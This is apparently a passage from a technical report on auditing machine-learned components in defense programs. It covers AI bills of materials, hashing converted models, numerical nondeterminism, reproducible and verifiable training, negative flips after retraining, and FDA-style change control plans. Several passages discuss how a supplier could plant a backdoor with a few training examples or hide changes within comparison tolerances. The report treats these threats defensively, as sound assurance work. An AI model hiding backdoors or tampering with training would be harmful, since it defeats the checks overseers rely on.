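A manifest identifies files but may not record where they came from. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a software product's components and their suppliers. If someone discovers a flaw in an image library, the program office can search its SBOMs for affected aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes growing interest in extending SBOMs to AI, under the name AIBOM.

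Two sets of government guidance on SBOMs appeared in 2026. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI system's SBOM. The 50 elements fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and operating performance. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including the National Security Agency, updated their general list of minimum elements. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026) adds hashes and the author's signature, but no elements specific to AI.

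| What a PCA needs | G7 elements for AI | CISA general elements |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weights, model file or related files | Hash of executable components; non-code files are optional |
| Architecture | Description | No specific element |
| Preprocessing | Description | Listed if it is a software component |
| Class list and thresholds | No named element | Optional, as configuration files |
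| Runtime libraries | Listed as dependencies | Listed with hashes |
| Prompts | No named element | Optional, as configuration files |
| Tool settings | Tools and outside services, but not their settings | Optional, as configuration files |

A contractor could follow either list and still omit the detector's threshold. The G7 elements also let an SBOM's author mark the model's hash as "unknown" if they don't have the file, which would leave the auditors nothing to compare. The performance elements cover things like uptime and delay, but not how many vehicles the detector finds.

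CISA also warns that a signature on an SBOM doesn't prove that the contents are accurate or complete, and suggests using tools that analyze compiled programs to find unlisted components. Auditors should therefore check the SBOM against the aircraft, as they would any other contractor document. A contract can require both a G7-style SBOM and a signed manifest of every file and setting that affects the output.

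### US defense requirements and current use

Neither the G7 nor the CISA guidance is mandatory, and the US Army has already scaled back a more ambitious plan. In October 2023, the US Army's *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Materials for AI/ML Ops (Project Linchpin)* asked industry how to automate an AIBOM for Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to set up shared environments and services for AI systems. *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, summarizes the request as covering the components needed to build, train, validate and configure a model. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, the Army then decided to ask vendors only for a "baseball card" of key facts and to improve its own ability to find bad code and poisoned data.

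The US Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024), adopted in August of that year, covers ordinary SBOMs for current and future programs on several acquisition routes, including major and urgent purchases. A detector program on one of these routes should confirm that the policy is still in force. Even under the policy, an ordinary SBOM might list the detector's image library without identifying its weights.

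Congress has approached the subject through broader security rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI the department uses, covering risks such as counterfeit parts and unauthorized access. Section 1513 calls for security requirements when the department buys AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the policy a deadline of 180 days, which fell in mid-June 2026.

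A signed manifest would help with both risks, but a general duty to manage them may not require a contractor to supply one. An auditor who wants to cite either section needs the wording of the resulting policy or contract clause.

An amendment drafted in the US House of Representatives (2026) in June would more directly require a machine-readable "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The document would have to contain enough detail for the Department of Defense to assess new vulnerabilities and integrity concerns affecting software, models or data. Until Congress enacts such a rule, a program office that wants this list has to require it in the contract.

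Model signing is already in commercial use. IBM publishes signatures for Granite models, partly to collect feedback. The October 2025 release of the signing tool was still labeled "Alpha", which normally means its developers expect further changes. A program that adopts the tool should therefore specify the version in its contract and keep a plain list of SHA-256 hashes with the audit record, because auditors can check the hashes on almost any computer.

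## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested

Hashes can connect an aircraft to its FCA results only if the testers ran the same files that the aircraft carries. They often ran an earlier form of the model. Developers usually train and test a detector on graphics processors (GPUs) in a laboratory, then convert it for a smaller flight computer. The conversion creates a new file with a new hash and may change some of the detector's outputs.

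In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call the converted model an executable inference model. They describe a check that it performs as well as the trained model, both on the test data and on new or disturbed inputs. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression or conversion.

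### What happens between the laboratory and the aircraft

| Step | What the engineers do | How an answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Rewrite the model in a format that the flight software can read | The two programs may treat a detail differently, such as pixels at the edge of the image |
| Reduced precision | Store each weight in fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32 | Almost every weight moves slightly |
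| Pruning | Remove weights or units that seem to contribute little | A rare input may have depended on them |
| Compilation | Merge layers and arrange the arithmetic for one kind of chip | The chip may round at different points |

Engineers take these steps to make the model smaller and faster. At 8 bits per weight, the detector's 20-megabyte file shrinks to about 5 megabytes, and many small chips process 8-bit numbers faster. The extra speed could determine whether the detector flags a vehicle within its three-second limit.

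### One weight in eight bits

Engineers call this reduction in precision "quantization". Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −1 and 1, and the conversion tool divides that range into 255 steps. Each step is 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.5034 is 64.18 steps from zero, so the tool stores the whole number 64. The flight computer reads this back as 64 × 2/255, or about 0.5020. The weight has changed by 0.0014, and no weight in the range can change by much more than half a step, or 0.0039.

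This result assumes that the tool counts its steps from zero. If it counts them from −1, the level nearest to 0.5034 is 0.5059. Two tools with the same range and the same number of bits can therefore produce different weights, so the audit record needs to include the tool's settings as well as its name.

The range matters even more. If a single weight in the layer is 10, the tool may widen the range to run from −10 to 10. Each step is then 10 times wider, and 0.5034 becomes 0.4706. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, which arose when a team at the company Gensyn trained a language model in 8-bit arithmetic. Their software adjusted the step sizes during training, and some grew wider than the range of the weights. The resulting rounding error overwhelmed the weights and made training unstable. The team stabilized it by recalculating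 each step size from the current weights.

Small rounding errors mainly affect borderline cases. Suppose the detector's last layer adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its weight. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly, the total typically shifts by about 0.07. Under the probability formula from the toy model, a truck with a total of 2 scores 0.88, and a shift of −0.07 lowers its score to 0.87. A half-hidden truck with a total of 0.05 scores 0.51. The same shift lowers its score to 0.495, just under the 0.50 threshold, so the converted detector misses it.

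### Measured effects on accuracy and single answers

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. The detector found 189 of 200 vehicles in wooded terrain on winter nights. Suppose the converted file also finds 189, but misses six trucks that the original found and finds six that the original missed. The score is still 94.5%, although 12 answers have changed. The six new misses are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. If all six newly missed trucks were covered in snow, the detector has a new weakness that the score doesn't show.

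Reduced precision is a likely source of such changes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared several causes of numerical differences in language models and found that the number format had the largest effect, followed by GPU type and the number of requests processed together.

Donaghy and colleagues trained the same language model twice on the same data in the same order, once in 8-bit arithmetic and once in a 16-bit format. The two models' final average losses differed by about 0.2. Loss here is the negative natural log of the probability a model gives the correct next word fragment, so that typical probability differed by roughly 20%. This is a substantial effect, but the team used 8-bit arithmetic throughout training, and converting a finished model to 8-bit arithmetic could do either more harm or less. Average loss also doesn't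 show which answers changed.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reported in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that training on a different type of GPU, like changing the random seed, can alter individual predictions even when accuracy stays similar.

The example closest to the vehicle detector is a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) warn that conversion can affect detection. They report the detector's precision before conversion but an estimated failure probability afterwards, so their results don't isolate the effect of the conversion. A program office should require its contractor to report the same measure before and after conversion, and how many of the model's answers changed in each operating condition.

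### Identical files, different answers

Two computers can run the same model file on the same image and produce slightly different scores. The main reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

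A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. Different GPUs divide the work differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. Chips can also differ in when they round. To calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 keeping three significant digits, one chip might round the product to 5.61 and get 0.01, while another rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088.

The number of inputs processed together, called the batch size, can also change a model's output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers asked a language model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. They used a setting that always selects the most probable next word fragment, so every answer should have been the same, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first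 102 fragments, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The model's answers varied because the batch size, which rises and falls with the number of requests reaching the server, changes how the GPU divides its sums. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which the GPU finishes its parallel work, but when the engineers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched bit for bit. After they fixed the order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on this work, reports a smaller average slowdown of 34%.

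The detector on the aircraft processes one frame at a time, but laboratory testers may process 32 together to finish sooner. Their scores could then differ slightly from the aircraft's, even with the same file and the same kind of chip. They can avoid this by testing one frame at a time.

Exact repetition is often possible when the conditions are fixed. Cankaya got identical bits from repeated runs when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Separate GPUs of the same model also gave identical results. The exception was software that lets parts of a chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Major updates to a software library changed the models' internal values by 1% to 5%.

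These were language models on data-center GPUs, and the detector may behave differently on its flight computer, so the auditors should first run it there twice on the same input. If every score repeats exactly, they can demand an exact match when they rerun recorded passes on the same configuration. Even a difference of 0.001 in a score would then need an explanation, such as an unrecorded library update.

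### Rebuilding a model from its data and code

In a reproducible software build, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same program, bit for bit. Reproducible training would give auditors much stronger trace links for a machine-learned model. Auditors currently rely on the contractor's log to show that training run 112 used dataset version 7 and produced model file 3.2. If they could repeat the run and get a file with the same hash, they would no longer have to trust the log.

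Getting identical results can be fairly simple on one type of GPU, and Srivastava and colleagues did so repeatedly. Durand and colleagues ran their training software in a mode that fixes the order of operations, and saved the code, software versions and hardware configuration for every run. A program office can ask for the same mode and records when a detector is small enough to train on one machine.

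Training with the same data, seed and settings can produce different weights on a different type of GPU. A rounding difference in the first training step changes the weights slightly, the next step starts from those weights, and the gap grows. Different makes of chip can also turn the same seed into different random numbers.

Srivastava and colleagues dealt with differences between GPUs by calculating in 64 bits and rounding each intermediate result to 32. Most of the differences are so small that the rounding removes them, but sometimes the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if results are rounded to two decimal places and the trainer's GPU produces 0.12501 while the auditor's produces 0.12499, the first rounds to 0.13 and the second to 0.12. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

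With this method, the team got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for both an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step. In the team's prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is a larger burden, because the trainer can't predict which decisions the auditor will need. The compressed log for the image classifier took 96 megabytes per training step, or about 7.5 terabytes over the 78,200 steps of a full run. The method also requires the trainer to share the data, the settings and the random choices. The team left the case of training across many GPUs for later work.

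### Finding the step where two runs part

If a rebuilt model doesn't match, the auditors need to find where the difference began. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a customer who hires two companies to run the same training job. Each company saves hashes of the model at regular points, and a referee looks for the first pair that differs.

For a run of 8,000 steps with 20 saved points, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The companies rerun those steps and save 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one. By then, the companies have repeated about 5% of the job. The referee finds the first operation within that step on which the companies disagree and recalculates only that operation, which takes far less computing power than running the model.

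This check works only if honest companies always get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that performs additions in the same order on different hardware. The library added about 60% to the time needed to train a language model with a billion weights. Because two companies each do the whole job, the customer pays for a little over three times the computing of one ordinary run. At least one company also has to be honest, because if both make the same false claim, there is no disagreement for the referee to settle.

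Donaghy and colleagues extended the library to a complete training run. They released their 1.6-billion-weight model with its data, code and saved checkpoints. An auditor can replay any training step on an ordinary processor or a different make of GPU and compare the result with the published hash. The run cost about five times as much as training with standard optimized software.

At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying the whole training run on one of their GPUs would take about two and a half years, so they propose that many auditors share the work. Checking a random sample is a weak substitute. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps has a 99% chance of catching a supplier who tampered with 500 of them, but a 1% chance if the supplier tampered with only one. They point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. They also describe the library as proprietary,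 so an outside auditor should ask to inspect it before relying on its hashes.

Other work suggests exact replay is still hard to use routinely. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which replays selected parts of outsourced language-model training, achieved exact matches when the hardware and software environments were the same. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimized for speed on mixed hardware. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would remove the need for a trusted auditor but take much longer. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, compared with six seconds for their own method.

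A successful rebuild proves that the declared data and code produced the model file, but it would also reproduce any errors caused by mislabeled images. If the supplier chose the random starting values, it would reproduce any backdoor hidden in them too. Durand and colleagues consider records of the training data good practice but less critical for certification than the finished model and its test set. That is reasonable when the program trusts its supplier. Otherwise the records matter more, because a rebuild can expose undisclosed training data that no ordinary test would reveal.

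### Accepting the converted file

Even a perfect rebuild reproduces only the laboratory file. The program still needs a reason to accept the converted file on the aircraft, and it can get one by controlling the conversion tool, comparing the two files' outputs or testing the converted file.

Controlling the tool usually takes the least effort, because a conversion needs far less computing than training. The contractor hands over the tested file, the exact version and settings of the tool, and any sample images that the tool uses to choose its ranges. The auditors then convert the file themselves and compare the hash of the result with that of the flight file. A match shows that the flight file came from the tested file and that nobody altered it. Durand and colleagues rely partly on their conversion giving the same result each time. Auditors should confirm this for their own tool, because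 some compilers time several versions of an operation on the chip and keep the fastest, so two runs can produce different files. The larger weakness is that a faulty tool will repeat its fault exactly, so the hashes will match even though the conversion is wrong.

To compare outputs, engineers run the tested file and the deployed file on the same images. The images don't need labels, so engineers can use 100,000 frames from ordinary flights, far more than the test set contains. They can also compare the files layer by layer to locate a fault. The contract has to state in advance how much the outputs may differ, and this tolerance should cover decisions as well as scores. If it only limits score differences to 0.02, a truck's score can fall from 0.51 to 0.49 and still be within tolerance, but with a display threshold of 0.50 the truck would disappear from the operator's screen.

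An overall limit on changed decisions is too loose because the changes could all fall in one condition. In wooded terrain on winter nights, the original detector missed 11 of 200 vehicles, and the test plan allows 14 misses. A 1% limit would permit 24 changed decisions in 2,400 passes. If all 24 were new misses in that condition, the converted detector would miss 35 vehicles there. A limit of three new misses in that condition would keep it within the plan.

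A check that allows a tolerance protects the program better against honest mistakes than against a dishonest supplier. *ReplayAudit*, which accepts only exact matches when it replays training, warns that an attacker could accumulate hidden changes that are each within the tolerance. A comparison on ordinary images would also miss a backdoor added during conversion, unless the images happened to contain its trigger. If the program doesn't trust whoever converts the model, the auditors should repeat the conversion themselves.

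Testing the converted file on the flight computer gives the most direct evidence. The results reflect the combined effects of the rounding, the compiler, the chip and the batch size, and testers can compare them directly with the performance requirement without having to show how closely the converted file matches the original. However, each type of flight computer and each new build needs its own test. If the contractor tries five conversions and submits the one with the best score, the testers have to treat all five as candidates.

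If each recorded pass for the vehicle detector lasts 10 seconds, the testers can replay all 2,400 on the converted file in under seven hours, so they should base the FCA on that file. The auditors can still repeat the conversion to preserve the trace to the training records, as Durand and colleagues do by tracking the model's architecture, weights and settings. Comparing outputs is more useful when a full test needs live flights, or when a minor software update calls for a quick check before a longer test. In every case, the FCA certificate should give the hash of the converted file, because the laboratory file's hash will not match the file on any aircraft at the PCA.

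## Reviewing a retrained model at the configuration control board

The functional configuration audit certificate no longer covers the detector once the contractor retrains it. The contractor submits an engineering change proposal, and the configuration control board has to decide how much of the audit to repeat.

### The partial-retest rule

The Department of Defense handbook does not require a new FCA for every change. When a Class I ECP brings a new design into the baseline, someone must verify that the new parts won't reduce the item's performance below its specification. The ECP sets the kind and amount of verification, which may be a test program as long as the original or only an analysis of how similar the new design is to the old one. The contractor has to carry out only the verifications that the ECP lists.

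This works well for the battery warning. If the contractor replaces a voltage sensor with another maker's sensor of the same range and accuracy, an engineer can compare the data sheets and show that the warning program will receive the same numbers. Nobody has to retest the ground station's display. The engineer can see which parts the change affects and can assume that two similar sensors will behave alike.

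Retraining can change every weight in a model, so no part of the model is outside the change, and models with similar designs can behave differently. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on the same ImageNet images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. An engineer who compared only their designs would have missed this difference. An old and a new detector have even less in common than these two copies, because the contractor usually retrains on new data.

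A contractor may reply that it started from the fielded weights and adjusted them only slightly. That may keep the two models closer, but the contractor has to show this by comparing their outputs.

The board can deal with this under the existing rule, which sets no upper limit on the tests an ECP can include, but it needs to ask for the tests before it votes.

### Classifying the change

If the program's configuration management plan doesn't mention weights, a contractor could call retraining a routine refresh and submit it as a Class II change, which doesn't need the board's approval. The table lists suggested entries for the plan.

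| Change | Suggested class | Reason | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | I | Answers may change in any operating condition | Replay every condition and measure false alarms |
| New decision threshold, same weights | I | It trades missed vehicles against false alarms | Recount from stored scores, then confirm on the flight computer |
| New training dataset, no training run yet | II | The delivered files stay the same | Check the labels and the counts for each condition |
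| New independent test set | I | It changes how the government verifies the requirement | Score the fielded model on the old and new sets |
| Same weights saved again with a new date | II | The hash changes but the answers should not | Confirm identical scores on recorded passes |

A threshold change affects every condition, but its effects are much easier to predict than those of retraining. The weights stay fixed, so each vehicle keeps its score, and lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 normally can't make the detector miss a vehicle it used to report. The testers can use the stored scores to count the extra false alarms.

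If a contractor submits new weights and a new threshold together, the board should also ask for results with the new weights at the old threshold. Otherwise a lower threshold could hide a weaker model. The contract should also require notice of any change to a model that a vendor hosts, so that the board can review it.

### A comparison on 2,000 cases

Suppose the program keeps 2,000 labeled vehicle passes to compare versions of its detector. The fielded detector gets 1,840 right (92%) and the retrained one gets 1,860 right (93%), so the contractor reports an improvement of one percentage point. Because both models ran on the same passes, the board can also ask how the answers changed.

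| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fielded model right** | 1,770 | 70 |
| **Fielded model wrong** | 90 | 70 |

The retrained model fixes 90 cases and breaks 70, and those 70 are negative flips. They make up half of its 140 mistakes.

Only the 160 cases on which one model was right and the other wrong can show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

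(90 − 70)² / (90 + 70) = 400 / 160 = 2.5

The corresponding p-value is about 0.11, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. This is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence would look even weaker if the board treated the scores as if they came from two separate sets of passes, which gives a p-value of about 0.23.

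A result of 0.11 also does not show that the models are interchangeable, because McNemar's test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks. A model that fixed 500 cases and broke 500 others would have a statistic of zero.

The board therefore has to look at where the flips occurred. In this example, 45 of the 70 negative flips occurred at night in snow. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 passes took place in those conditions, and that the new model fixes only five of them.

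| Cases | Fielded model right | Retrained model right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in snow (300) | 276 (92.0%) | 236 (78.7%) | 5 | 45 |
| All others (1,700) | 1,564 (92.0%) | 1,624 (95.5%) | 85 | 25 |
| Total (2,000) | 1,840 (92.0%) | 1,860 (93.0%) | 90 | 70 |

The retrained model has lost more than 13 percentage points at night in snow, but a gain of 3.5 points in all other conditions hides the loss. For the snow cases alone, McNemar's statistic is 40²/50 = 32, with a p-value below one in 10 million. Checking 12 conditions instead of one would not explain a result that extreme.

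Snowy nights make up 15% of this set. If they made up more than about 21% of a unit's flying, the retrained model would be worse on average too. It would also fail the specification, because with a detection rate of 78.7% it would miss about 43 vehicles in a test of 200, and the plan allows 14 misses.

Before rejecting the model, the board should ask to see the 45 passes. If they all come from one flight, they may amount to a single failure, and the p-value would be far too small. If they come from 20 flights, the weakness is probably general. Crews who have flown with the old detector for a winter would be especially at risk, because they have learned to rely on it in these conditions.

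### Research on negative flips

Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip rate" for the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong. In the example it is 70/2,000, or 3.5%. They compared many pairs of image classifiers and found that the rate was above zero for every pair. Even replacing AlexNet, an early classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

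Less accurate models have more room for flips, so the team also defined a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old model's accuracy × new model's error rate)

The denominator is the flip rate we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. For the detector it is 0.92 × 0.07 = 6.4%, so the relative rate is 3.5/6.4, or about 54%. When Yan and colleagues trained one small classifier twice on the same ImageNet data, the relative rate was 30%.

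They also tested focal distillation, a way to reduce flips. It adds a penalty during training when the new model's output moves away from the old model's, and the penalty is heavier on images that the old model got right. For the small classifier, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models cut the flip rate further, to 1.7%, but the combined model had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and a small flight computer might not run it fast enough.

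Adding new categories makes the problem worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains that each new category crowds the existing ones, so a small shift in a boundary can make a previously correct answer wrong. When categories were added to an ImageNet classifier, ordinary retraining turned 9.2% of the cases from the original categories from right to wrong. The paper's method favors the original categories during training and also learns from two reference models, the old one and a new one trained normally. It reduced the rate to about 6%, and one version did this without raising the overall error rate. A program that teaches the detector to recognize boats should therefore expect it to miss some trucks it previously recognized.

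Ricci and colleagues also note that, in extreme cases, flips can affect answers the old model gave with high confidence. A contractor who retests only the borderline cases could miss these flips.

These methods are worth requiring in a contract, but the board would still need to count flips by condition. Focal distillation applies its penalty only to training images, so it gives little protection in conditions with few of them. A rate of 2.4% would still mean about 47 negative flips in 2,000 cases, which could include all 45 of those at night in snow.

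### What the board's package should contain

An ECP for a retrained model should give the board enough evidence to find a loss like this one. The package should include:

- the old and new manifests, with every difference marked, so the board can see whether the contractor also changed a library or a setting
- the reason for retraining, and the number of training images added and removed in each operating condition
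- the paired table for each condition, with every negative flip available for someone outside the development team to view
- results against the specification for the converted file on the flight computer, including false alarms
- a comparison with the version that passed the original FCA as well as with the fielded version
- a log of every candidate the contractor trained and every use of the test set
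- the tests that the contractor must still run after approval, with their pass marks
- a plan for installing the new files, telling operators what has changed and returning to the old version

The installation plan matters because a squadron may take weeks to update its aircraft. During that time, two crews on the same mission could have detectors with different weaknesses, so the plan should let each crew see which version it has. For changes to many units, the Department of Defense handbook says that planners must define how far to verify the change on each unit and which records to keep.

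### Full re-audit, tiered retesting or limits set in advance

A full re-audit gives the most protection. For the detector, replaying the recorded passes takes little effort, but replacing an overused test set of 2,400 passes takes 120 flights if each flight yields 20 usable passes.

Under risk-tiered retesting, the board matches the tests to the change. A new threshold might need only a recount. Retraining on more images of familiar kinds might need a full replay, plus new flights in a few conditions. A new camera or a new role for the detector would need a complete FCA. This approach is weak because someone has to decide where the risk is before seeing the results. If the contractor had added only images of open terrain by day, few people would have chosen snowy nights for extra tests. The board should therefore scale the new flights to the risk but replay every condition after every retraining.

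The board can also approve a kind of change and its acceptance thresholds once, in advance, and let the contractor install any version that meets them. This is the fastest arrangement and the easiest to reconcile with a 30-day fielding target, but the board has to anticipate problems that it would otherwise notice when reviewing a particular package.

### The FDA's change control plans

Medical regulation has the most developed example of limits set in advance. A December 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the FDA's current guidance for AI. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a legal alert that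 the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The table adapts them to the detector, with invented limits. A program that borrows the wording should check it against the 2025 version.

| Part | What the FDA asks for | A version for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retraining on new images from the 12 operating conditions, with the same camera, architecture and vehicle classes |
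| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | In each condition, no more than 14 misses in 200 new passes and a net loss of no more than 10 cases |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Effects on false alarms, processing speed and crews used to the old version |

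One of the FDA's examples is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the program still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original did. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. If the new version also predicts instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no tests for it. In another example, a manufacturer makes a change that the plan allows but needs a new application because it judged the results against a different ground truth.

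Several of these rules would suit a CCB. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing only with the latest version would let small losses add up. If the detector finds 94% of vehicles and each update is allowed to lose one percentage point, five updates could bring it down to 89%, below the requirement. If an update misses its pass marks, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause outside the plan, which makes it harder to keep testing until something passes. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep repeated use of the test data from biasing the results, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

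The limits have to balance the risk of failing a good detector against the risk of passing a worse one. Suppose a retrained detector is exactly as good as the old one, and 8% of the answers change in each condition, as in the 2,000-case comparison. If the plan allowed a net loss of up to five cases in 200, the detector would fail in at least one of the 12 conditions about 65% of the time by chance alone. Raising the limit to 10 reduces this to about 5%, but a detector that had truly lost five percentage points in one condition would then pass the comparison there about half the time. Reducing both risks requires more test cases.

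A CCB could probably adopt such a plan under existing rules by approving it as a single Class I ECP that lists the tests for every later update. The contract would have to provide for this, and any update outside the plan would need its own ECP.

### What would not carry over to weapons

The vehicle detector only advises an operator, so it is a reasonable candidate for this kind of plan. The case is much weaker for a model that selects targets for a weapon.

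An enemy will try to defeat a targeting model. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which an updated model is fooled by manipulated inputs that the old model resisted. A retrained model could recognize ordinary trucks as well as before but become easier to fool with a painted pattern. Each update would need its own attack tests, and tests that the board approved a year earlier might not include the enemy's current methods.

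The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but after a strike, nobody may be able to reach the site to check what the model identified. A vehicle that the model never flagged leaves no record of the miss. Even when an error is found, restoring an earlier version of the model can't undo a strike on the wrong vehicle.

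Enforcement would be different too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device under federal law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The FDA is separate from the companies it regulates, but in a weapons program the same department pays for the model, approves the plan and uses the result. The FDA also recommends public summaries of the planned changes and test methods. A weapons program would have good reason to keep these secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had followed them.

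The law requires changes made under an FDA plan to stay within the device's intended use. A weapons program would have to define intended use very narrowly, because a new type of target or a new region could change who is at risk and might require another review under the directive on autonomous weapons. For a weapons model, the board could save time preparing tests by approving the test methods in advance, but still vote on each retrained version.

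### Changing software between flights on the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, has already changed learned software much faster than a normal board would allow. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, and flew them several times within days in December 2022. DARPA acknowledged that the flights differed in places from the simulations in which the developers had trained the agents.

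Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team took less than a year to go from first installing the agents to flying them in dogfights against a crewed F-16. It changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The line count shows how fast the team worked, but it is a poor measure of retraining because one training run can replace every weight without changing any code.

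Agents from a related program changed even faster. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) that the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. He credited the aircraft's "safety trip" system, which, according to The Air Current, monitors more than 200 limits to keep it within safe bounds. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s, and its core stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers in 2022.

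The team had other safeguards. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, though Kohler reports they never had to during the dogfights. The agents also flew defensive maneuvers before nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The program kept the part that protected the aircraft fixed and let the agents change. A board could copy this by making the safety system a separate configuration item under full Class I control, but it would have to test that item thoroughly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer protective program that passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Even if those had been 14 independent trials under the same conditions, they would have shown with 90% confidence only that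 the success rate was at least about 85%.

The evidence for the agents has grown but is still narrow. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft had no real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has begun to close. In 2026, the aircraft made 27 autonomous test intercepts across eight flights, with agents using live infrared data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes a statement that missile-evasion agents flew over 100 test points and that what they had learned in simulation transferred well to flight. These were still experiments with trained crews over a test range.

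The safety trips also protected the aircraft rather than the mission. If a new agent flew badly, the system or the pilot could take over, and the team lost a test point. A detector that misses a truck at night in snow doesn't exceed any speed, altitude or load limit, so no safety trip would activate. A program office that cites the X-62A to justify updating its detector within hours would still need the paired comparison for each condition.

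## Accepting behavioral evidence in place of inspection

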